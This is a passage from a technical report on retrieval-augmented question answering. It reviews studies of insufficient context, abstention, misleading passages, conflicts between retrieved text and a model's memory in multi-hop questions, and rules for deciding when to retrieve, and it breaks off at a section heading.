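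A retriever picked five Wikipedia passages for each HotpotQA question, and Gemini classified the passages as sufficient to answer only 44% of the questions. The figure was 44.6% for MuSiQue and 77.4% for FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts that comes with hand-picked web pages.

The MuSiQue figure is odd, because the 20 paragraphs that come with each answerable question are meant to cover every hop. The researchers' 6,000-token cutoff can't explain it, since 20 MuSiQue paragraphs usually total only about 1,700 words. Some questions may depend on a link that the paragraphs leave unstated, and Gemini may have missed links that were stated. The "insufficient" group for MuSiQue therefore probably includes some questions that are answerable from the text.

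### What models do when a step is missing

The researchers then had four models answer the questions with written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
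| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

Many errors remained even when the text was sufficient to answer the question. In some cases the official answer conflicted with the text, and in others the model had all the facts but failed to combine them.

Models also gave many right answers when the text was insufficient. A model may guess correctly on a yes-or-no question, remember the whole answer, or take one hop from the text and another from memory. For example, one question asks which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in the TV series *Married... with Children*. The passages list the actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to remember the role. Similarly, an article that names only Wonder may be enough for a model that remembers who his mother was.

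The 115 hand-labeled pairs show more clearly what happens when information is missing, because people decided which texts were insufficient. There were 52 such pairs, with these results:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
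| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

The same models abstained on only 2% to 11% of the 63 pairs with sufficient text, so they did respond to the missing information. But they still gave false answers to 15% to 40% of the questions that the text couldn't answer. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Insufficient text compared with no text

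Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that any text at all may make a model more confident.

These figures cover all the retrieved text, though, not just insufficient text, and a model should abstain less when the text contains the answer. The paper doesn't name the test set for this comparison, but Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA. If the figures come from FreshQA, about 23% of the questions had insufficient text, so an abstention rate of 18.6% could be close to right, depending on which questions Gemini abstained on.

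*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary by two of the same researchers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. But the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search found too little. Those questions may be harder, so the difference probably overstates the harm from insufficient text.

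Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered the same questions with and without retrieved text. On MuSiQue, retrieved text reduced its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8% and raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, abstentions rose from 7.6% to 9.2% and wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. On average, then, retrieval didn't make this model less truthful, but these averages include questions for which the text was sufficient, so they could hide harm from insufficient text.

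All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested small open models, which still sometimes leaned toward answering when the text lacked the answer. The test didn't include the leading commercial models.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Always abstaining when the text is insufficient is the simplest policy, but it can lose many right answers. For every 100 MuSiQue questions, about 55 had text that Gemini labelled insufficient, and GPT-4o answered 34 of those correctly. Abstaining on all 55 would lose those 34 right answers to prevent at most 21 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining on all of them raises the score only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.6 points.

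Joren and colleagues therefore combined sufficiency with the model's confidence. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they collected 20 answers and had the model judge five times whether an answer was correct. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

chance that the answer is not a hallucination = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

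s = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not. Training sets a, b and c. Suppose they are −2, 4 and 1. An answer with 60% confidence then has an 80% chance of passing if the text is sufficient and a 60% chance if it isn't. A system that requires a 70% chance would give the answer in the first case and withhold it in the second. Even with insufficient text, it would give an answer with 80% confidence, which has a 77% chance of passing.

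Raising the required chance of being correct makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. Adding sufficiency to confidence improved accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 2 27B, the gain was more than 10 points when the system answered only the questions it was surest about. Adding sufficiency didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue. The researchers think this is because Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so low confidence already predicted most of its errors.

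The method has another weakness on multi-hop questions. To save computation, the researchers used a smaller model, FLAMe, to judge sufficiency. FLAMe can't read long texts, so they split each text into chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the whole text sufficient if any one chunk was. If the article about "Superstition" is in one chunk and the entry for Hardaway in another, neither chunk is sufficient alone, and the system would wrongly count the answer as unsupported. A typical set of MuSiQue paragraphs is long enough to need two chunks.

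Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". When these 400 were questions with insufficient text, training lowered the model's abstention rate on test questions from 11.8% to 2.2% and its share of correct answers from 28.8% to 23%.

A model can also check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient and state what is missing. Zhou, Liu and Dou (2025), in *How Credible Is an Answer From Retrieval-Augmented LLMs?*, illustrate this with a HotpotQA question about whether the directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. If the passages cover only Derrickson, a model may invent a difference. They first prompt the model to decline if the passages are insufficient, then prompt it for a new search query, in this case for Wood's nationality.

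Google has since built a similar check into a commercial product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system in which one model reads the retrieved text and a draft answer, lists any missing facts and requests another search. The system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions from FramesQA, a multi-hop test, even though it had to choose among four document collections. It also plans its searches and rewrites its queries, so this score doesn't show how much the sufficiency check contributes. The score also doesn't show how often the system abstains when no collection contains the answer.

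### Passages that point to the wrong answer

A distracting passage can make a model miss a question it would have answered correctly from memory. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, give the example of who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Without retrieval, the open model Llama 2 13B correctly named Steve Burton. It answered incorrectly when given a passage that matched the name Jason but was about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

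In one study, researchers tested Llama 2 on five question sets, four of them multi-hop. The model wrote out intermediate questions and received the top Google result for each. The results raised scores on three sets but lowered them on the other two, where few questions have a passage that answers them, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. Replacing the top result with a passage retrieved for a different question lowered scores on all five sets.

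To limit the damage, Yoran and colleagues tried a filter based on entailment, which means that one text supports the truth of another. The model answers each question twice, once from memory and once with retrieved passages. A smaller model then checks whether the passages support the final answer and every intermediate answer. If they support all of them, the system gives the retrieval-based answer; otherwise it gives the answer from memory.

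With the filter, retrieval no longer lowered the score on any set, but it helped less where it had been useful. Yoran and colleagues found that the filter was too strict and discarded relevant passages.

The all-or-nothing rule makes this likely. If the smaller model recognizes support for any one answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would approve a fully supported chain of three answers only 73% of the time. The rule also rejects chains that the article supports only in part. For example, an article might supply Wonder's name while the model supplies his mother's name from memory. The filter would discard the whole chain because the article doesn't support the second step, and a model that can't recall the singer from memory would lose a correct answer.

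Joren and colleagues found that a larger entailment model was similarly strict, even when they gave it the official answer. It accepted only 73% of the texts that people had labeled sufficient, although 94% of all the texts it accepted had that label. An entailment filter can also approve a wrong chain, such as one that runs through Beck, if a passage seems to support each step.

Yoran and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to cope with distractors, and the trained model beat the filter on all three datasets where they tested both. For each step in the training examples, they randomly chose the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage from an unrelated search. About 1,000 single-hop questions, or 500 multi-hop ones, were enough to train it. When given unrelated passages, the model did about as well as one trained without retrieval, so it had largely learned to ignore them.

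### Needed passages that are far apart

Even when the text is sufficient, a model may fail because of where the passages appear in the prompt. Earlier research found that models are often more likely to miss a fact in the middle of a long prompt than one near the beginning or end. For multi-hop questions, the distance between the needed passages is also a factor. For the "Superstition" question, an article about the song may rank first and the entry for Hardaway fifteenth, with 13 other passages between them.

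Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested this with questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Each prompt contained 20 documents, including one for every hop. Two needed documents can occupy 190 pairs of positions, and four can occupy 4,845 sets of positions, so the team tested only a few arrangements. The needed documents were next to each other in five of these and separated by distractors in another three or four.

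GPT-3.5 Turbo and MPT-7B, a small open model, generally did better when the needed documents were adjacent. Writing out their reasoning improved both models' scores in most cases but didn't remove the effect of position. Shortening the documents made position matter less, but usually lowered accuracy because the short versions left out needed facts. The average MuSiQue document went from 85 words to 32.

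Distance may not account for the whole difference. Some of the adjacent arrangements put all the needed documents at the start or end of the prompt, where models tend to find facts most easily. That isn't possible when distractors separate the documents. A cleaner test would change the distance while keeping the average position the same. The models date from 2023, so the results don't show how large the effect is in current models.

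### Whether one correct fact makes wrong answers more confident

Partial evidence might also do harm by making a model more confident about the steps it has to guess. *Anchored Confabulation*, a paper from April 2026, bases this claim on a rise in its score from 0.613 to 0.656 when the prompt included the correct answer to one of three hops.

This score compares how confident the model sounds on two groups of questions. The author tested one system that retrieved passages in the ordinary way and another that also searched a network of facts extracted from them. The second system had a higher F1 on 99 questions and did no better on the other 61. The score is the probability that, for one question drawn at random from each group, the model sounds more confident on the one from the 99. It is not the share of answers that were both confident and wrong. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence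 does not help predict which group a question belongs to. The author measured confidence by counting hedging phrases and specific names in the answer given with ordinary retrieval.

The author sorted the questions before adding any facts and didn't re-sort them afterward. If an added fact led the model to correct its answer to one of the 99 questions and state it firmly, the score could rise even though the model had improved. The groups also don't separate right answers from wrong ones, because a question on which both systems failed equally would be among the 61.

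The paper reports that 0.613 and 0.656 are each significantly above 0.5, but does not test the difference between them. By a standard formula, each score has a standard error of about 0.044, roughly the size of the increase. A test that accounted for both scores coming from the same questions might be more sensitive, but the paper's other results give little reason to expect a reliable increase. The paper also repeats the experiment with two other models and rescores the Claude answers using a broader measure of confidence.

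| Model and confidence measure | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, original** | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, broader** | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5, original** | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5, broader** | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, original** | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |

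Adding one fact raised the score in two of the five rows and lowered it in the other three. For Sonnet, the score for the same answers rose with one measure of confidence and fell with the other.

The paper also proposes a law that the number of facts that trigger the effect equals the number of hops divided by three, rounded down. This gives zero facts for two hops, one for three or four, and two for six. Only the three-hop result shows the predicted rise. With four hops, one fact lowered the score from 0.672 to 0.649 on 76 questions, yet the paper describes this as a weaker version of the predicted rise. The score barely changed with two hops, and the paper doesn't test six. The law also gives the same number for every model, although Haiku's score peaked at two facts with the original measure.

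The author also used the law to predict that IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step, would score higher after the first extra search. With GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.575 to 0.557.

The fall to near 0.5 with all three facts is more consistent for the Claude models, but it is weak evidence that missing facts cause false confidence, because the answer to the third hop is also the answer to the whole question and the model can copy it. To test the claim directly, a researcher would need to regrade the answers after adding each fact and count those that were both confident and wrong.

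## Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Suppose a model remembers that Stevie Wonder's mother was Lula Mae Hardaway, but a search returns a page that names another woman. This disagreement between parametric memory and retrieved text is called a memory-context conflict. The page may be wrong, but the memory could also be out of date or never have been right.

### How far a passage can stray

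In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each model answered first from memory and then with a passage that contained the answer. The researchers then altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names at three levels, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

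The table shows what the models did when their closed-book answer was right and the passage was wrong.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Kept the right answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus** | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| **Llama 3** | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
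| **GPT-3.5** | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

When only the passage was right, GPT-4o accepted the correction 90.3% of the time and kept its own wrong answer 4.1% of the time. It was therefore much more likely to trust a false passage than to reject a true one. The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, half its rate in the table. The other models' figures are also half their rates, apparently because the measure divides by the total number of both kinds of case.

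Models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the one they remembered. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg in the source. GPT-4o remembered 20 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the correct passage and 45 mg from an altered one, but kept its answer of 20 mg when given passages altered to 3, 12 or 300 mg. Plausible errors are therefore the hardest to catch. The same tendency could make a model reject a correct figure that is far from the incorrect one it remembers.

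Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the average probability of the answer's tokens. For each rise of 10 percentage points in this probability, models followed the passage 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. The comparison is between different questions, so other features of well-known facts may explain part of the difference. Using average token probabilities to choose between the closed-book answer and the answer given with the passage raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

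With four more documents on related subjects, GPT-4o adopted false answers 38% of the time instead of 58%, but Claude Opus also accepted correct answers less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%. Extra documents do harm if they repeat a false answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), adding up to three documents that supported a false answer lowered the score of an ordinary retrieval prompt by 46%.

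GPT-4o wrote the *ClashEval* questions, and some of them are faulty. One gives the Olympic record for 10,000 meters of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would mean skating at more than 700 km/h.

### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

Newer models can be just as easy to mislead. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98%.

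These rates probably overstate the problem. The three models could answer only 46% to 62% of the questions from memory, so they often had no correct answer to abandon. The prompt also contained only the false sentence and the question, so a model could reasonably treat the sentence as a premise the user wanted it to accept. In a second test, with 100 questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the models to use their own knowledge. The same three models then followed the false sentence only 6% to 12% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 71%.

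Well-known facts were harder to displace, which agrees with the effect of confidence in *ClashEval*. When Claude had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it switched to the false answer for 95% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 72% of those with the most.

Jeripity Venkata also suggests that earlier studies disagree because they used different kinds of passage. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced only the name in a passage, leaving details that still fitted the original, and models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed about 96% of them. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by giving the same models both kinds of passage.

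Lai and Huang (2026) studied the prompt more closely in *FutureBench*, using 3,629 questions about dated events. Their basic prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. For events before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers and o4-mini adopted 33.9%. Three other models adopted 80% to 82%.

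With a second prompt, the models had to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also treat it as the main basis for the answer. This raised the share of false answers they adopted to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and 87.0% for o4-mini. A check for relevance and consistency can't catch a false passage that is well written. On a question about whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, o4-mini rejected a passage naming Julián Castro with the basic prompt but accepted it with the second.

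The second prompt also made models abstain when the passage was true, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. This restored 98.9% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under the second prompt. With true passages, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that under the basic prompt.

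The warning helped much less with later events, because the models could answer only 1% to 10% of those questions correctly from memory. On 902 of these questions, the warning lowered the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers from 82.3% to 75.2%. All these rates depend on Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the passages and judged the answers. A second model agreed with 92% of its judgments in a sample, but no person checked them.

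### Weighing the sources token by token

Prompting leaves the model to determine how much to rely on each source. Decoding methods instead change the probabilities the model uses to pick each token. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested one such method, Intent-Guided Decoding, on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The study used three test sets whose passages support the right answer and three whose passages contradict it. In the conflicting sets, closed-book accuracy ranged from 73% to 93% on CounterFact, from 60% to 92% on NQ-Swap and from 39% to 61% on ConflictBank. These scores are a rough guide to how many right answers could be recovered by having the model trust its memory over the passage.

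These figures may be higher than in ordinary use, because the questions with conflicting passages seem to be disproportionately about facts that the models know well. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions from memory but only 37.2% of those from KILT-NQ, one of the sets with correct passages, even though both sets come from Natural Questions.

For each token, the method calculates three sets of probabilities. The first comes from the user's full prompt. The second comes from a prompt that tells the model to follow a short extract from the passage. The third comes from memory alone, averaged over three wordings of the prompt. The method combines them like this:

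p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × (p_passage(v) / p_memory(v))^λ

Here v is a possible next token, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. A positive λ moves the answer toward the passage, a negative λ moves it toward memory, and zero leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that with the full prompt, a false name from the passage has a probability of 60% and the remembered name has 40%. With the passage prompt, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and with the memory prompt, they are 20% and 80%. If λ is −0.5, the final probabilities are 20% for the false name and 80% for the remembered one. If λ is 0.5, they are 90% and 10%.

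λ depends strongly on the user's instruction. The method starts with 90% trust in the passage if the user wants an answer strictly from it, and 30% if the user wants the truth. It then adjusts for confidence, measured by how strongly each source favors a few tokens over the rest. Under the truth instruction, the passage outweighs memory only if its confidence score is more than 2.3 times as high. Under the strict instruction, memory needs a score more than nine times as high as the passage's to outweigh it.

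The correction is zero when the two sources give similar probabilities. It is weaker when the extract gives little support for the answer or when the three memory prompts disagree. The method skips the correction and uses the remembered answer directly when the memory prompts mostly agree, they give that answer at least three times the probability of the passage's answer, and the full prompt doesn't favor the passage's answer.

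The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 32B when the instruction was to put the truth first.

| Test set | Passage | From memory | Ordinary retrieval | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KILT-NQ** | Right | 35.4% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| **TriviaQA** | Right | 62.0% | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| **SQuAD** | Right | 32.4% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| **ConflictBank** | Wrong | 56.4% | 15.0% | 50.2% |
| **NQ-Swap** | Wrong | 70.0% | 27.0% | 71.5% |
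| **CounterFact** | Wrong | 84.6% | 10.0% | 75.4% |

The largest gain for any model was 65.4 points, on CounterFact. When the passages were correct, the largest loss was 7.2 points, for Phi-4 on KILT-NQ. Across the conflicting sets, the share of answers that copied the false passage fell from 57.9% to 22.5%, and the share of right answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%. The rest were refusals or other wrong answers.

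The trade is worthwhile only if enough of the passages are false. With Qwen3 32B, the method raises overall accuracy only if more than about 5% of passages are false. With Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, the threshold is about 14%. These thresholds are based on each model's average gains and losses over the test sets, and they would be higher for facts that the models know less well. The method also runs five prompts for each token and needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

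### Which source counts as right

Jin and colleagues also tested the strict instruction and counted the passage's answer as right, even when it was false. Qwen3 32B then scored 99.0% on CounterFact with ordinary retrieval, compared with 10.0% under the truth instruction. The two scores come from different prompts and so from different answers, but changing which answer counts as right can cause the same reversal even when the model's answers stay the same. On a set of false passages, a model that always follows the text scores 100% if the passage's answer counts as right and 0% if the true answer does. A model that always answers from correct memory gets the opposite scores.

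When a passage contradicts the facts, researchers differ on which answer to count as correct, though they often give their measures similar names, such as accuracy or faithfulness. *ClashEval* and *FutureBench* accept the answer that is true in the world, while *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) accepts the one the passage supports. Yun, Kwon and Kim replaced every fact in the chains behind multi-hop questions from MuSiQue with fiction and told models to answer only from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell from 59.1% with the original passages to 50.9% with the fictional ones.

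Yun and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of overriding remembered facts, but it could have other causes. A model that misses a link in the original passages can still answer from memory, which it can't do when the answer is invented. A language model rewrote the passages, so some of them may also be unclear. The drop alone doesn't show how often Gemini gave the remembered answer instead of the fictional one.

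The same disagreement affects what counts as a hallucination. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, count any content that the retrieved text doesn't support, which can include a true fact from memory. They avoid the conflict by using only Wikipedia facts dated after the models' training. In an example from *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a passage claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that agrees is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world.

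Following the passage more often would raise Gemini's score on *CRiT-QA* but lower GPT-4o's accuracy on the altered passages in *ClashEval*, so scores from the two kinds of test can't be ranked together. Such tests would be easier to compare with separate rates for following the passage, keeping the remembered answer and giving some other answer.

### False bridges and false last facts

The effect of a false passage on a chain depends on which hop it concerns. If the model accepts a page that wrongly names Jeff Beck as the original singer of "Superstition", it will next search for Beck's mother.

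Once the system is searching for Beck's mother, the model's memory may not help it catch the error, because an accurate page about her contradicts nothing the model remembers. The only clear chance to catch it is at the earlier passage about who sang the song, which does conflict with the model's memory. In a four-hop chain, a false first fact can misdirect all three remaining searches.

A false last fact does less damage than a false bridge. If one page correctly leads the model to Wonder but another gives the wrong name for his mother, the search is still about the right person and may also return pages that name Hardaway. The rest of the chain stays correct. However, if the model adopts a false last fact, its answer is always wrong, whereas a false bridge can still lead to the right answer, as in the question about Billy Giles.

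Most experiments on memory-context conflict can't test this difference because they use single-hop questions. Wu and colleagues excluded questions that need several steps, and Lai and Huang gave each model a single passage with no further searches. Chen and colleagues took a third of their questions from HotpotQA but don't report where in the chain the altered fact fell. Across all their questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly when given altered passages. A prompt telling it to override passages that conflicted with established facts raised this to 73.5%. Having it write out the passage's answer and its own, then look for the claim behind any conflict, raised it to 78.1%.

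*CRiT-QA* comes closer, because Yun and colleagues gave each question false chains that branch off from the correct one at different hops. But they report results by chain length, not by the hop where the model went wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 45% on two-hop and three-hop questions and 41% on four-hop ones. Questions with more hops also came with more false chains, so chain length alone may not explain the drop.

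In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on conflicts at intermediate steps, although their passages correct the model's memory instead of misleading it. They divided 500 multi-hop questions into single facts, found which facts each model got wrong and added the correct versions to the prompt. For example, a model asked where the UK prime minister's spouse was born might still remember Rishi Sunak as prime minister. The added fact would name Keir Starmer, who held the office when the researchers built the test in 2025.

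The corrections raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 49.8% to 93.7% and Qwen3 8B's from 26.8% to 91.6%, but Llama 3.2 11B barely improved, from 32.6% to 34.0%. So some models can accept a corrected fact and continue reasoning from it. Not every case was a true conflict, because a model might have had no firm belief about a fact it got wrong. Feng and colleagues also found cases where a model answered correctly using an outdated person who happened to share the relevant detail with the current one.

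Feng and colleagues traced where reasoning chains left out a required fact in multi-hop questions, coding problems and math. Depending on the type of problem, 7.9% to 14.6% of the facts were the first to go missing from a chain, and another 7.6% to 32.2% went missing later. The researchers call the later omissions propagated errors, but their count doesn't prove that the first omission caused them. They also don't compare a wrong bridge with a wrong last fact.

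*MAGIC* (2025) reports that models were worse at detecting contradictions between passages when this required several hops, and that they often couldn't locate the conflict even when they detected one. In the chemistry experiment by Astaraki and colleagues, accuracy was much lower when a model carried a wrong substance into later searches, but those errors didn't come from planted passages. A direct test would falsify only the bridge in one copy of a question and only the last fact in another, then record every search as well as the answer.

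### Following the text or defending memory

Following the text is most clearly right when the model can't have learned the answer, as with a company's internal documents or recent news. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o correctly answered 8.8% of the news questions from memory and 97.1% when given a correct passage. Text can also correct what the model remembers. A model that always answered from memory would keep naming a former prime minister. And someone who asks what a contract or a novel says wants the answer in the text, even if the model remembers something different.

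Following the text is also a good default if false passages are rare. Across all *ClashEval* questions, GPT-4o scored 46.7% from memory and 94.1% with correct passages. If 5% of passages were false, then for every 100 questions, the correct passages would add about 45 right answers and the false ones would remove fewer than two. The benchmark doesn't show how common false passages are in practice, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included many of them.

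That average offers little protection against planted text, because an attacker can choose the question, write a plausible passage and repeat the claim on several pages. When Chen and colleagues inserted common misconceptions into the retrieved text, ordinary retrieval scored 15.0%. Trusting memory over a retrieved passage is easiest to justify for well-known facts that don't change, such as who first recorded a famous song, because models are most likely to have learned these correctly.

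A system can also apply the two policies to different hops of the same question. For "Superstition", it could require strong evidence before replacing Wonder as the singer, but let a single good source supply or correct his mother's name. None of these experiments tests this combination.

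## Deciding whether to retrieve before or during an answer

Searching only when necessary could save a system time and money, and avoid some conflicts between memory and text because the model would read fewer false passages. But the system has to decide whether to search before it has any passages to judge, using only the question and whatever the model has written so far.

### When a search is worth its cost

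Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a from memory and with probability b from retrieved text. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and retrieval costs c points. Answering from memory then earns a points on average, and retrieval earns b − c. Retrieval is the better choice when

b − a > c

The term c expresses the money and delay of a search on the same scale as accuracy. A company that would run up to 20 extra searches to gain one right answer has in effect set c at 0.05. The table applies the rule to three invented questions, using c = 0.05.

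| Right from memory (a) | Right with retrieval (b) | b − a | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 12% | 0.02 | Memory |
| **60%** | 90% | 0.30 | Retrieval |
| **80%** | 70% | −0.10 | Memory |

A low value of a does not by itself justify a search. For 100 questions like the one with a at 10%, searching would add two right answers but would need to add more than five to be worthwhile. This can happen when a subject is so obscure that the collection contains little about it either. A search can be worthwhile even when memory is usually right, such as when a is 60% and b is 90%.

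The same can happen with real questions. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B 500 questions from each of six test sets and counted an answer as right if it contained the official one. On MuSiQue, the model got 10.6% right from memory and 10.0% right with passages from one BM25 search. Searching for every question didn't improve accuracy, even though the model got most of them wrong from memory.

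If each wrong answer also loses w points, answering from memory scores a − (1 − a)w on average and answering with retrieval scores b − (1 − b)w − c. The system should abstain when both scores are negative. Suppose w is 3, a is 20%, b is 50% and c is 0.05. Memory would lose 2.2 points per question on average and retrieval would lose 1.05, so the system should abstain. Retrieval would score better than abstaining only if b were above about 76%.

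These formulas assume that a system must answer once it has searched. If it can still abstain after finding that the passages are insufficient, searching is worth somewhat more.

Nobody knows a and b for an individual question, so a system needs a signal to use in their place. Most signals that researchers have tried give some information about a but little about b.

### Popularity thresholds

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) proposed one of the first rules of this kind in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 single-hop questions, by filling templates such as "Who was the director of …?" with Wikidata facts covering 16 types of relation. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article.

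The largest GPT-3 model tested answered 35% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion weights did almost as well on those 4,000, at about 15%, so greater size mainly improved accuracy on popular subjects.

The researchers then gave GPT-3 the top Wikipedia paragraph from Contriever, a retriever that compares meanings. The results can be put in a table like the invented one at the start of this report.

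| | Retrieval-based answer right | Retrieval-based answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book answer right** | 24% | 10% |
| **Closed-book answer wrong** | 17% | 49% |

Answering from memory alone scored about 34% and answering with retrieval about 41%. Choosing the better method for each question would have scored 51%. Bad search results explain much of retrieval's harm. The retrieved paragraph contained an official answer for 88% of the questions that only retrieval got right, but for only 14% of those that only memory got right.

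Mallen and colleagues retrieve a paragraph when the subject's popularity is below a threshold and otherwise rely on the model's memory. They set a separate threshold for each relation, choosing the one that gave the highest accuracy on questions set aside for tuning. Popularity matters more for some relations than for others. Models named the directors of popular films much more reliably than those of obscure ones, but they did well at naming a subject's country at every level of popularity, probably because the subject's name often reveals the country.

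Because the researchers chose each threshold by its effect on final accuracy, the rule reflects both a and b. If retrieval works badly for a relation, tuning lowers that relation's threshold. But the rule leaves out c, so it triggers a search even when the gain is tiny.

The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with a technique in which GPT-3 writes a background passage before answering, so its score isn't directly comparable with the 51% for a perfect selector.

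The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 roughly in half on PopQA. With BM25 as the retriever, the system retrieved text for only 40% of the questions. On EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects, the rule cut the cost by 15% with no loss of accuracy. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained little because they could answer so few questions from memory that the rule almost always triggered a search.

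Popularity is a much poorer guide to when to retrieve for multi-hop questions. "Superstition" is a famous song, so a system following the rule would probably skip the search, even though far fewer texts mention Wonder's mother. An obscure bridge entity makes the problem worse. A question about the birthplace of a famous film's editor names only the film, and the editor's own page may have almost no readers. A system could check the editor's popularity instead, but only after it had completed the first hop, either from memory or by searching.

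### Classifying questions by the searches they need

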